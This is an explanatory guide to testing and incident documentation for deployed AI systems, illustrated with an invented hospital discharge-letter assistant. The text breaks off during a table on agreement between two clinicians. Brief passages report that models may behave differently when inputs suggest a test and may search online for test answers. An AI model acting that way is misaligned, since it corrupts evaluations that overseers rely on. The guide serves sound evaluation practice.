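# Testing and incident documentation for deployed AI systems

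## What has to be recorded, and why testing before release is not enough

Testing and incident documentation are ways to find out how an artificial intelligence (AI) system behaves and keep a record that other people can check. Testers give the system tasks with known answers, or ask qualified people to judge its output. Once the system is in use, staff note what goes wrong, look for the cause and write down what they changed. Without a record of an error, an organisation can hardly tell whether its correction worked, and outsiders have to rely on what the organisation tells them.

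Two parties usually share the work. The provider develops an AI system and supplies it under its own name. The deployer uses the system in its own work or offers it to its own users.

An assistant that drafts hospital discharge letters serves as an example here. The assistant and all events and figures attached to it are invented. A patient's family doctor uses the discharge letter to learn what happened in hospital and which medicines to continue. A software company is the provider and a hospital is the deployer. A hospital doctor opens the patient's file, asks for a draft, corrects it and signs it.

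### The model and the system around it

The invented assistant is built around a language model, but the model alone could not write a discharge letter. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as trained parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) together with their architecture (the arrangement of calculations that uses those numbers). It defines a system as one or more models, an interface that takes inputs and delivers outputs, and the configuration that connects these with any other components. Recital 97 of the EU AI Act, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, makes much the same distinction. It treats a model as an essential part of a system, but a model becomes a system only with further components, such as a user interface.

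The hospital's system therefore includes the written instructions that accompany each request, the connection to the patient database, the code that inserts the medicines list and the screen where the doctor edits the letter. A fault in any of these can spoil a letter while the model works as before. The distinction between the model and the system can also decide who is held responsible for a failure. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case in which a court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot application, of producing obscene material. The court attributed the fault to the developers rather than the underlying model because components they had built around the model had elicited the material.

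Recording only "we tested the model" is not enough. A test result applies to the particular combination of parts that produced it, and the same model with new instructions is a different system.

### What tests in advance cannot reach

In testing before release, testers choose the cases and know the right answers, and no patient is harmed by a wrong one. Once the system is in use, nobody selects the cases, and nobody knows that a letter is wrong until somebody checks it. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) describes assessments before release as tests for anticipated failures in controlled settings. It describes incident monitoring as the systematic collection of data after release that lets an organisation detect an incident and understand its causes.

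People find new uses for a system. Suppose the provider tested the invented assistant on letters for adult surgical patients, and then the children's ward begins to use it. Doses for children depend on body weight, and the test set (the examples the provider kept out of training to measure performance) contained no children. Risk management standards ask organisations to state the intended use, but Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, argue that planners of the most general systems must look beyond it. Such a system's capabilities depend on context, the wording of requests and connected tools, and they find that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse it.

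Inputs can change while the use stays the same. If the hospital's doctors start dictating their notes instead of typing them, the assistant receives text with misheard drug names. A test set of typed notes doesn't measure how the assistant handles those errors.

Components change too. *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice* (Turri, 2026) lists data updates, retraining of the model and responses to earlier incidents among the points at which things can go wrong. The last is easy to forget, but a correction is also a change and can introduce a new fault. Changes can also come from outside the provider. The European Commission's *Recital 155*, part of the EU AI Act's explanatory text, calls for monitoring to cover interaction with other AI systems, devices and software where relevant. In the invented hospital, the supplier of the patient database renames the field that holds allergies.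 The assistant has not been changed, but its request for allergies now comes back empty, and it writes "No known allergies" in the letter of a patient who is allergic to penicillin.

Testing before release can easily miss rare errors. If an error occurs in a share *p* of letters, independently from one letter to the next, the chance that *n* test letters contain no example of it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Suppose the invented assistant confuses two patients with the same surname once in 2,000 letters, and the provider tests 500 letters. The chance that none of them contains the error is (1 − 1/2,000)⁵⁰⁰, or about 78%. A hospital that sends 40,000 letters a year should then expect about 20 of them to contain it. To have a 95% chance of finding the error at least once, the provider would need about 6,000 test letters, and someone competent would have to read them all. This calculation also assumes that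 the test letters resemble the real ones, which is doubtful given the children's ward and the dictated notes described earlier.

Early testing is still useful because a test with a known answer catches the common errors before they reach a patient. Such tests can also catch some later errors. The fault in this case went undetected because the hospital did not tell the provider about the database update. If it had, repeating one test on a patient with an allergy would have exposed the fault.

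### Performance deficiency, malfunction and unintended output

"It got the letter wrong" is a poor entry in any record, because different kinds of error call for different remedies.

A performance deficiency means that the system does its task less well than its stated requirement. Suppose the requirement for the invented assistant is that 98% of letters list every current medicine with the right dose. In a test of 500 letters, 470 do, which is 94%. Nothing is broken, but the provider has to improve the system or withdraw the 98% claim. Without a stated requirement, there would be no deficiency to record.

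A malfunction occurs when a fault makes the system depart from its specification. In this invented example, the specification requires the assistant to stop and warn the doctor if laboratory results fail to load. One night the connection times out, the warning does not appear, and the assistant drafts the letter without the results.

An unintended output is an output or action that nobody asked for or wanted, whether or not any part of the system is broken. For example, one draft contains the sentence "The patient should not drive for four weeks," although no doctor gave that advice. Every component worked as specified, and the medicines are all correct.

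The allergy letter is both a malfunction and an unintended output. The connection no longer delivers the field that the specification requires, and the assistant made a false statement. Both are worth recording, because the record of the malfunction helps a technician find the renamed field, but doesn't explain why the assistant turned missing information into a denial. Repairing the connection would not stop the assistant from doing the same when another field goes missing.

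Other organisations define these categories differently. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a presentation from the US standards institute NIST, lists "hallucinations" (fluent false statements) as malfunctions. By that definition the driving advice would also be a malfunction, so malfunction counts from different organisations may not be comparable.

### Five documents and the links between them

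The work produces five documents, and provider and deployer often each hold a part of the same one.

| Document | What it contains | Who normally holds it |
|---|---|---|
| List of known risks | Failures that people foresee or have already seen, with the safeguard against each | Provider for the product, deployer for its own way of using it |
| Test record | What the testers tested, who they were, on what data, with what result, and the date | Provider for tests before release, deployer for trials on its own cases |
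| Event log | Automatic, time-stamped entries for what the system received, did and produced | Whoever runs the part of the software that generates them |
| Incident record | One incident, its effects, its cause and the response | Deployer first, since its staff see the effects; provider for problems that customers report |
| Change record | Each alteration to the system, with its date, author and reason | Provider for model and software, deployer for local settings and connected databases |

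The links between entries matter as much as the entries. In the invented case, the provider lists "letter misstates an allergy" as item 7 of the known risks. Because of item 7, the testers include 60 patients with allergies. They find no errors and enter the result in the test record. On 14 May the database update goes live, and the hospital's technicians note it in the change record. From that morning, the event log contains requests for allergies that returned empty replies. Two days later, a pharmacist who happens to know the patient refuses to dispense penicillin and telephones the ward.

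The ward opens an incident record, using the same form as for near misses, and attaches the log entries for that letter. A search of the log for the same empty reply finds 31 more letters, which staff check by hand. The provider changes the software so that an empty reply stops the draft, and records the change in the change record under the incident's number. It then repeats the 60 allergy cases and adds one with an empty reply. This is a regression test, which is repeated after every change to show that an old error has not returned and that nothing else has broken. The result goes into the test record, and the new cause is added to item 7 on the list of known risks. Without the incident's number in the change record, an engineer tidying the code a year later might see the new stop as a nuisance and remove it.

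Under the EU AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must keep the automatically generated logs under their control for at least six months (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*). Deployers must do the same for the logs they control, and must also monitor the system and inform the provider of risks and serious incidents (European Commission, *Article 26*). The provider must collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's lifetime, including some from deployers (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 72 Post-Market Monitoring by Providers*). An amending regulation has since deferred the dates for the high-risk rules, according to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*. Until these duties apply, a hospital that wants the provider's logs would be wise to put that in the contract. Sidhu and colleagues point out that no single party can see every sign of harm, because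 those signs are spread across cloud companies, developers and the applications built on their models.

### Where the practice comes from

Software engineers had standards for test documents, IEEE 829 and later ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119-3, before anyone wrote comparable ones for AI. In 2019 Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards, which describe a model's intended uses and limitations; system cards extend the idea to whole systems. Ziosi and colleagues call the adoption of both uneven. Incident records draw more on aviation. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, cites an 81-fold fall in air deaths per passenger mile since 1970 and credits it partly to the industry's constant examination of itself. The database began as a spreadsheet in 2018, according to its founder in *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026). The title gives the number of reports in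 the database by May 2026, and several reports may concern one incident. McGregor rejected "accidents", "failures" and "malfunctions" as names for the entries because those words leave out intended harm. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs its own monitor, which draws on news coverage, according to *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025).

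### What counts as an AI incident

The OECD and the AI Incident Database part ways over harm that nearly happened. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, give the OECD's definition: an AI incident is an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm. The harm may be:

- injury or damage to people's health
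- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violation of human rights, or of legal duties that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

If the event "could plausibly lead" to such harm, it is an AI hazard, and the OECD puts near misses there.

The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event" to people, property or the environment, in which an AI system is implicated. An event counts as near harm only if the system helped create a chain of events that could readily have caused harm, and something outside the system broke the chain. If a robot moves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power, that is near harm. If the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, it usually is not, because a built-in safeguard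 worked as intended.

If the patient in the invented allergy letter takes the penicillin and falls ill, both definitions count it as an incident. If the pharmacist refuses to dispense the penicillin, it would be an incident under the database's definition and a hazard under the OECD's. If the hospital doctor strikes out the false line before signing, it would probably not be an incident under the database's definition, because the database's guide counts operators and workflows as possible parts of a system and the doctor's review is a planned safeguard. The fault could still be a hazard under the OECD's wording.

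Another difference is that the database's editors record public allegations without ruling on them, while a hospital has to establish what happened to its own patient.

There is still no agreement on these points. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts near misses as incidents and notes that no consensus definition existed as of July 2025. A year later, Sidhu and colleagues still listed the boundary between incident and near miss as an open problem. Laws use narrower definitions, such as the EU AI Act's "serious incident". In its own records, an organisation can define an incident as any event in which an AI system contributed to harm or broke a limit set for it, and a near miss as any event that could readily have become an incident.

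The choice of definition changes how many incidents are counted. In an early classification of 100 incidents on the AI Incident Database's site, 41 had caused harm, 15 were near misses and 44 were unclear. Under the OECD's definition, the 15 near misses would count as hazards, and the 44 unclear cases would need more information to classify. An incident record that states whether harm occurred, and if not, who or what prevented it, lets a later reader apply either definition.

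## Testing the software and the model against datasets

A test score, like an incident count, depends on a definition. If the provider of the hypothetical discharge-letter assistant defines a "correct" letter only after reading the results, it will probably choose a definition that the assistant meets. The provider therefore writes down the requirement first. It then tests the ordinary software, the model on a test set, and the assembled system, and writes the test record.

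### Requirements and pass marks

A testable requirement specifies the cases, the output, the measure and the pass mark. "Letters should be accurate" specifies only the output. The earlier requirement, that 98% of letters have a complete and correct medicines list, specifies all four once the provider restricts it to adult surgical patients.

A single pass mark treats all errors alike, although a missing vitamin tablet matters much less than a missing blood thinner. The provider of the invented assistant therefore adds a pass mark of 95% for stating the follow-up that the family doctor must arrange, and allows no letter that denies a recorded allergy. NIST's *Measure*, part of the US standards institute's guidance on AI risk, advises organisations to define acceptable limits for performance, including the distribution of errors, and to document the metrics they considered but did not use.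 This record would expose a provider that made a weak system look good by trying five metrics and reporting only the most flattering one.

The pass mark also needs a justification, which often comes from how accurately the work is done now. *Statement 26* of the Australian government's technical standard for AI suggests comparing a system with a reference, which may be an older version or people doing the work by hand. At the invented hospital, a system that scores 98% would be slightly more accurate than the doctors if they get the medicines list right in 97% of their own letters, but less accurate if they get it right in 99.5%.

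### The ordinary software

Much of the invented assistant is conventional code, including the parts that fetch a patient's data and insert the medicines list. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) treats programs that follow human-written rules as ordinary software, for which standard test methods are enough. The specification defines the correct result, so any wrong result is a failure, and testers don't need to calculate the percentage of correct results.

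The most useful tests cover awkward cases. Testers can make the database return an empty reply, let the connection time out, enter two patients with the same surname and birthday, or give one patient forty medicines. These tests take minutes, and testers can repeat them after every change. They can also catch rare faults that a random sample of letters would miss, such as mixing up two patients with the same surname.

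*Statement 27* of the Australian standard also requires a test of the logging. Testers check that the system records its warnings and errors, and that each change carries a time, a version and the name of whoever made it. This test is easy to skip because a broken log causes no trouble until someone needs it after an incident. *Statement 26* recommends tracing test cases to requirements and risks. In the invented case, this makes it easy to see which known risks have no test.

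### Drawing the test set

Testers have to evaluate the model differently from the software, by taking a sample of cases and estimating how often the system fails. The Department of Defense explains that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, partly because their outputs are hard to predict and can change with small changes in the input.

That estimate applies to real use only if the sample comes from real use. The invented provider obtains a list of last year's discharges from the wards that will use the assistant and draws 1,000 at random. Staff who pick "typical" patients by hand tend to leave out the thick, contradictory files, which are probably the hardest for the assistant. Restricting the draw also limits which patients the results cover. In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, Grolleau, Alsentzer and colleagues (2025) tested AI-written discharge summaries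 on 30 randomly drawn adult patients at Stanford Health Care. They included only stays of 2 to 14 days, so their scores do not cover patients who went home after one night.

A random sample will contain few rare cases, so the provider can add a second set of hand-picked or made-up patients, such as people with kidney failure or several allergies. It should report those results separately, because a pass rate on chosen cases does not estimate the pass rate in daily use.

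Someone then has to decide the correct answers, preferably before anyone sees the assistant's drafts. For medicines, a pharmacist can work through each chart and write down the correct discharge list. The letter a doctor signed last year is a poor answer key because doctors make mistakes too, and the assistant would be marked wrong for avoiding them.

The account of the hospital stay is harder to test. Grolleau and colleagues had senior physicians choose three facts per patient that a good summary must include, such as a new diagnosis or a changed treatment. This gave 90 facts, so testers could check each summary for specific facts instead of judging its overall quality. One model, GPT-4o, included 48% of the facts when it received all the notes at once and 65% when it worked through them in steps. But the physicians took the facts from the original human-written summaries, so the test probably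 also lacked anything important that the first doctor had left out.

### Checking for leakage

Leakage means that the answers, or something close to them, reached the system before or during the test, so the score partly measures memory. A provider that trains its own model can search the training data for patients and long passages that also appear in the test set. If the provider buys a model, it usually can't see the training data, but it can test the model on private letters written after training ended and compare the score with the score on older letters. A clear drop on the newer letters may indicate leakage, though a change in the patients could also explain it. According to Defense One (2026), the US standards institute runs a voluntary programme that tests models on blind data, which developers are not meant to use for training.

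The provider's own staff can cause leakage without noticing if they read the failures, improve the instructions, run the same letters again and report the higher score. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, counts this among the most common and consequential mistakes. It recommends three non-overlapping sets: two to five cases for first experiments, about 70–80% of the material for adjusting the system, and the remaining 20–30% for the final score. These percentages are a rule of thumb, and the absolute number of cases usually matters more. If the provider changes the system because it failed the final test, the next final score needs new letters, though the old ones can still serve as regression tests.

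Past patients' files already contain the signed discharge letter, which the hypothetical assistant could copy during a test. Testers therefore have to restore each file to its state just before the letter was due. They should also switch off internet access unless the task needs it, since the International Network warns that models may search for test answers online.

### What a score can support

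Suppose that 940 of the 1,000 invented letters list every medicine correctly. The score is 94%, but another 1,000 patients would give a slightly different figure. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty: if testers drew many samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. The Wilson interval is a good choice for proportions:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

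Here *p* is the share of correct letters, *n* is the number of letters, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 940 correct letters out of 1,000, the interval is about 92.4% to 95.3%. All of it lies below the 98% pass mark, so random variation in the sample does not plausibly explain the low score.

Showing that a system passes is harder than showing that it fails. If 980 of 1,000 letters are correct, the score is 98%, but the interval runs from 96.9% to 98.7%, so the true rate could be a full point below the required 98%. If the provider requires the lower end of the interval to reach 98%, the assistant needs 989 correct letters. For a minor requirement, a hospital might accept the looser rule that only the score has to reach 98%. The provider has to choose the rule before the test.

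An average can hide a group of patients for whom the system works badly. Suppose 40 of the 1,000 letters came from dictated notes and 34 of those (85%) were correct, with an interval of about 71% to 93%. At the error rate for the other letters, the provider would have expected about two errors in this subgroup, and it found six. The difference justifies looking further, but the interval is too wide to show whether the assistant is slightly or much worse with dictation. If the provider drew 400 such letters and again found 85% correct, the interval would narrow to about 81% to 88%. A provider that wants to measure performance on a subgroup therefore has to plan for enough of its cases when drawing the sample.

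If reviewers find no dangerous error in the 1,000 letters, the upper 95% limit on the true rate is about 0.3%, because the earlier formula for missing a rare error gives about a 5% chance of 1,000 clean letters at that rate. The simplest textbook interval doesn't work here, since it would run from zero to zero. In general, after *n* cases without an error, the upper limit is roughly 3/*n*, a shortcut known as the rule of three. A rate of 0.3% would mean 120 dangerous letters a year in the invented hospital, which produces 40,000 letters a year, and 300 a day if all the provider's customers together produced 100,000 letters a day. To bring the limit down to one in 10,000, reviewers would have to read about 30,000 letters and find no dangerous error.

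The rule counts only cases in which the error could have occurred. If 150 of the 1,000 patients have an allergy and no letter in the test denies one, the error rate among such patients could still be as high as about 2%. The cases must also be independent. A thousand letters about 200 people who each came back five times provide less evidence than letters about a thousand different people.

### Repeated runs

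The same file can produce different drafts. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice of words is, but the International Network points out that outputs vary even at temperature zero, for instance because of how the hosting company groups requests. *Statement 26* warns that a single run may not be enough to tell whether a case has passed.

Suppose the invented assistant drafts every letter five times, and 94% of all drafts are correct. The errors could all be in the letters of 60 patients, whose drafts are wrong every time. Something in those patients' files is then probably the cause, and a technician can look for it there. Or every draft could have the same 6% chance of an error. In that case only about 73% of patients would get five correct drafts, and the next error could turn up in anyone's letter.

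Some developers count a task as solved if any one of several attempts succeeds. This would overstate the assistant's performance, since a hospital doctor asks for one draft and edits it. The relevant figure here is the average over single drafts. Its uncertainty interval must account for repeated drafts about the same patient, because 5,000 drafts about 1,000 patients provide less information than one draft for each of 5,000 patients. NIST's report AI 800-3 uses generalised linear mixed models for such calculations, which can separate differences between questions from differences between runs. NIST found that these statistical models often measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques on data from 22 leading language models and three public tests.

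### When there is no single right answer

A test set with fixed answers is poorly suited to judging whole letters that a system writes as free text, because two good letters about the same patient may not have a sentence in common. But the medicines, doses, allergies and dates in a letter do have right answers, and a program can check many of them against the pharmacist's list.

*Statement 26* recommends metamorphic testing for systems without an exact expected output. Testers change the input in a known way and check that the output responds as it should. If they raise a dose in the invented patient's file from 5 to 10 milligrams, the dose in the letter must change too. If they only rearrange the notes, the medicines list must stay the same. Testers don't need a correct letter to compare against, but a letter can pass these tests and still be badly incomplete.

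For the remaining text, testers can write a scoring guide that divides quality into questions and describes each scoring level. "Does the letter state what the family doctor must arrange, and by when?" is easier to answer consistently than "Is this a helpful letter?" The three facts per patient in the Stanford study worked this way.

Grading 1,000 letters by hand takes a long time, so many testers use an automated grader, a second language model that grades each letter using the scoring guide. Croxford and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, compared such graders with physicians on a standard scale for clinical summaries. The best grader agreed closely with the physicians and took 22 seconds per summary, against about ten minutes for a person, as *Artificial Authority* reports. At those speeds, grading 1,000 letters would take about six hours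 instead of 167.

### How far to trust an automated grader

Graders do best on narrow questions. Li, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) reviewed 49 studies in *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* and found agreement scores of 0.82 to 0.93 on structured documents but only 0.47 to 0.71 on complex reasoning. On the reasoning tasks, physicians agreed with one another barely more than they agreed with the grader, so part of the lower agreement reflects real disagreement about medicine.

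In the Stanford study, which is the closest to the invented assistant, ten models voted on whether each summary contained each key fact. Grolleau and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The vote reached 0.81 against the majority of seven physicians, while a single physician averaged 0.67 against the majority of the other six. The study had only 30 patients and the two intervals overlap widely, so the result supports the claim that the vote was about as good as one physician, but not that it was better. *DischargeSim* (2025) used a looser question, which of two simulated discharge conversations was better, and found a kappa of 0.59 between the grader and the experts and 0.72 between the two experts.

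A grader that agrees with people on most answers can still produce the wrong pass rate. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a test of answers to legal questions, the grader and people agreed on 88.3% of answers. Yet the grader passed 62.1% of them and people passed 72.0%, because in most disagreements the grader failed an answer that people passed. With a pass mark of 70%, the system would have passed based on people's grades but failed based on the grader's.

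That grader was too strict, but in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), all four graders were too lenient when judged against the stricter of two clinicians. Across 50 answers, each grader made 10 to 16 lenient errors and one to four strict ones. Lenient errors are worse for a hospital than strict ones, and an overall agreement figure would not show which kind was more common.

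A grader's agreement rate also depends on which experts' verdicts it is compared with. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a study whose grader agreed with at least one expert in 83% of cases but with the majority of experts in only 51%. The median across the 13 studies whose agreement rates the paper compares was also 83%, so a reader who sees that figure needs to know whether it means agreement with at least one expert or with the majority.

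Having several graders vote can cancel errors they make independently, which may be why the Stanford group's vote beat most of its single graders, but it cannot remove errors they all share. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) examined two small models whose scores correlated at 0.53 with each other but only at 0.28 and 0.34 with human ratings. Li, Akhtar and colleagues warn that a grader from the same model family as the system under test may have the same knowledge gaps and so miss the same errors. In 27 of their 49 studies, all the graders came from OpenAI's GPT family.

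A grader that works on one kind of text may not work on another. *BenGER* (2026), a test of legal reasoning in German law, found that a grader could replace an expert for answers written by people but not for answers written by AI, although the sample of reviewers was small. A provider should therefore check its grader on the assistant's own drafts, not on old letters by doctors. *AI Consilium* (2026) recommends checking the grader separately on each criterion, citing a comparison in which the best of five graders matched clinicians on only some of eleven criteria.

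Of the 49 studies that Li, Akhtar and colleagues reviewed, 13 skipped this check and involved no human experts. Reviewers can do it without reading every letter. Suppose an automated grader assesses the follow-up instructions in the 1,000 invented letters, passes 950 and fails 50. Reviewers read all 50 failures and find that 44 are real. They also read 200 of the passed letters, drawn at random, and find four, or 2%, that should have failed. At that rate, the 950 passed letters would contain about 19 errors, which brings the estimated total to 63. The corrected score is 93.7%, below the 95% pass mark that the grader's own count had just reached. Because the 2% rate rests on only four errors, the true score could be anywhere from about 91% to 95%. Reviewers read 250 letters instead of 1,000 to get this estimate. If the provider changes the grader's model or the scoring guide, it has to repeat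 the check.

### The assembled system

The US National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) distinguishes an AI component, a complete system, and a system working with its human operator. Each can fail in ways the previous one could not, so each needs its own test.

The invented provider first tested the model with complete files that the testers had prepared, and 940 letters were correct. It then put the same patients into a copy of the hospital's database and let the assembled assistant fetch everything itself, and only 921 letters were correct. In the 19 additional failures, the patient took more than 20 medicines, and the connection passed on only the first 20. Because both tests used the same patients, the provider could tell that the additional failures came from the parts around the model.

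The test setup should match the planned use, including the settings, the safety filters and the company that hosts the model. The inputs should also look real. The International Network warns that a model may behave differently when the input suggests a test, as a file headed "TEST PATIENT 17" would.

Because doctors edit the drafts, the provider can also test their review by planting known errors in drafts, asking hospital doctors to edit them in the test copy, and counting how many errors survive. If doctors catch nine out of ten wrong doses, their review is a useful safeguard, but if they catch only half, the provider cannot rely on it to excuse a weak model. *Statement 27* also requires tests of human control, which here would include checking that a doctor can discard a draft and that no letter can be sent without a signature.

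### The test record

The provider writes the test record while the details are fresh. The record should let another tester repeat the test and let someone who distrusts the provider see where the score came from.

| Field | Entry in the invented case |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Check the medicines requirement: at least 98% of letters complete, with right doses; the provider set the pass mark on 3 March |
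| People | Who ran the test, who built the system, who checked the answers, who signed the report and when |
| Exact versions | Assistant 2.3 with its code identifier; dated version of the model; company hosting it; version of the database connection |
| Settings | Full text of the instructions, temperature, reasoning effort, safety filters, internet access |
| Data source | 1,000 discharges drawn at random from last year's list; adult surgical wards only; checks for leakage and their results |
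| Answers and grading | Pharmacist's lists; scoring guide; version of any automated grader and its check against people |
| Results | 940 of 1,000 correct, interval 92.4% to 95.3%; 34 of 40 for dictated notes; number of runs per letter |
| Failures | All 60 wrong letters, sorted by type of error, with inputs and outputs attached |
| Tests not run | No children's letters, because the hospital supplied none; name of the person who accepted the gap |
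| Decision | Failed; no release until the provider corrects the system and tests it on new letters |

Versions need to be recorded exactly because, as the International Network explains, different companies may host the same model with materially different capabilities. For example, one may allow shorter inputs. The Network advises testers to keep the full inputs and outputs, including those of the automated grader, and to label each run as a trial or a final test. Without the labels, a reader cannot tell whether the reported score came from the only final run or was the best of twelve runs.

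The tests that providers are most tempted to leave out of their documentation are the ones they did not run. NIST asks organisations to document the risks they will not measure and to justify the decision. In the invented case, the entry stating that the assistant had not been tested on children's letters would have warned the children's ward before it started using the assistant.

### What official texts ask for

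The European Commission's *Annex IV*, which lists the technical documentation the EU AI Act requires for high-risk systems, is the most demanding text on paperwork. Providers must describe their testing procedures, the test data and its main characteristics, and the metrics for accuracy and possible discrimination. They must include test logs and all test reports, "dated and signed by the responsible persons". They must also state the system's accuracy for the specific groups of people on whom they intend it to be used, identify foreseeable unintended outcomes, and explain why the metrics suit the system. These requirements will apply to private companies once the deferred dates for high-risk systems arrive.

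The Australian standard is written for government agencies and deals more with how tests are carried out. Under *Statement 26*, agencies must keep formal test data separate from development data, give testers and developers some independence from each other, and define how they decide whether a test case has passed. *Statement 27* adds that people must verify the design of the tests. Neither statement requires the signed reports that the EU does, although a signed report doesn't guarantee that the test was well designed.

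The US defence guidebook advises government test teams on testing datasets, the models trained on them and the systems that contain those models. It urges testers to join a project early, while they can still make sure the requirements are testable. Its first release leaves problems specific to generative AI to later releases, so it offers limited help with an assistant that writes letters.

ISO (2025), the international standards body, published ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 in November 2025 as a technical specification, a type of document for work not yet ready to become a full international standard. The 34-page document applies the older ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119 software testing standards to AI, with tests selected according to a system's risks. According to the final draft, which ISO put to a vote in June 2025, the test documents in the older series can be used for any AI system. A software company with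 established templates can therefore keep them and add the fields that AI requires. The draft also lists a companion part on text-to-text generative systems, which would fit the invented assistant more closely.

Newer American guidance is still in draft. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (January 2026) covers automated tests of language models, and the International Network's guide builds on that draft. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (August 2026) describes a method for building a set of tests around an organisation's own objectives.

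Neither Annex IV nor the two Australian statements set a numerical pass mark or a minimum number of test cases. The provider chooses both, so anyone judging a test record should check that the pass mark is dated before the results.

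## Using human testers with domain expertise

The test record of the hypothetical discharge-letter assistant shows that 60 of 1,000 letters had a wrong medicines list, but not how many of those errors could hurt someone. To find out, the provider needs domain experts, meaning people qualified in the field where the system is used rather than in AI. For this assistant, they are hospital doctors, pharmacists and the family doctors who receive the letters.

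### What experts add to a test set

Domain experts know which cases are hard and can write tests around them. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* tested OpenAI's consumer health tool on 60 cases written by clinicians, each in 16 variations. The tool recognised strokes and severe allergic reactions, but it underestimated the urgency of 52% of the emergencies. For example, it told patients with a dangerous complication of diabetes to see a doctor within a day or two. In borderline cases, having family or friends play down the symptoms multiplied the odds of a changed recommendation by about 12 (interval 3.7 to 36.6), mostly towards less urgent care.

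Experts also judge how serious an error is. Suppose two of the invented letters schedule a blood test three weeks after discharge instead of three days. A program comparing dates counts two identical errors. A doctor sees that one patient only needs a routine cholesterol check, while the other has just started warfarin, a blood thinner whose dose depends on these tests, and could bleed dangerously before the test. The provider should give its experts a written severity scale, from "no effect" to "could cause serious injury", and ask them to rate the harm an error could do, even if this patient escaped it.

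Domain experts can also red-team the system, which means trying to make it fail. In a hypothetical test, a pharmacist who knows that surgeons often pause a blood thinner before an operation and restart it afterwards writes a patient file that mentions the restart only in a nurse's note. The assistant lists the drug as permanently stopped, and the provider adds the file to its hand-picked test cases.

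Some failures appear only in real work. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) describes a study in which physicians watched every conversation, ready to stop any that met preset safety criteria. They stopped none but corrected or added to up to six. By the rule of three, zero stops in 98 conversations is compatible with a true stop rate as high as about 3%. The study took place at one hospital, had no comparison group, and received funding from Google's parent company. Because the physicians stepped in, the results apply to a supervised chatbot, and a record of such a trial has to count corrections as well as stops.

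### Choosing the experts and recording who they were

Testers need relevant experience as well as a medical degree. The provider needs both a hospital surgeon, who can tell whether the invented letter describes the operation correctly, and a family doctor, who is more likely to notice that it leaves out who should remove the stitches.

Under TRIPOD-LLM, a reporting checklist for medical research on language models, researchers should state the background and experience of the people who rated the answers, as the completed checklist in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) shows. The International Actuarial Association's *Testing of Artificial Intelligence Models or Systems* (2025) recommends giving labellers detailed instructions and having several people label the same data independently, so that testers can check how consistent the labels are.

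Independence is harder to arrange. *Testing the Black Box* (2026) points out that the organisations best placed to study health chatbots are often the ones that build and deploy them. A provider usually has to pay its experts, and a hospital's own doctors may want the project to succeed. The record needs to disclose such ties, though they don't disqualify an expert.

| What to record | Entry in the invented case |
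|---|---|
| Qualifications | Clinician A: hospital surgeon, 9 years; clinician B: family doctor, 14 years |
| Independence | A works at the hospital buying the assistant; the provider pays both by the hour; neither helped to build it |
| Instructions | Scoring guide, version 4; practice on 20 other letters, which do not count |
| Cases seen | The same 100 letters in different random orders; neither saw the other's verdicts |
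| Time spent | A: 10 hours; B: 14 hours |
| Disagreements | 20 letters, with each clinician's original verdict, the reasons and the final verdict |
| Concerns | Each concern in the expert's own words, what the provider decided, who decided it and why |

The time an expert spends matters because one who spends a minute on a long letter has probably not compared it with the patient's file. *CQA-Eval* (2025), a study of how to evaluate answers to clinical questions, recorded the experts' average time per answer in seconds, how confident they felt, and how easy they found the task. A provider can use these kinds of records to find verdicts worth rechecking.

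Expert time is also the main cost. In *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025), reviewers needed about 80 to 170 hours to review 1,000 conversations with ten responses each. Few providers can afford to repeat that after every change, so experts usually see samples too small to rule out rare errors. It makes sense to have programs check doses and dates on the large test set and to reserve experts for judging severity, spotting missing content and looking for new failures.

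### How far two experts agree

If two qualified people often reach different verdicts on the same letter, a score based on one of them partly depends on who did the grading. Suppose clinicians A and B accept or reject the 100 invented letters as follows:

| | B accepts | B rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A accepts | 70 | 12 | 82 |
| A rejects | 8 | 10 | 18 |
| Total | 78 | 22 | 100 |

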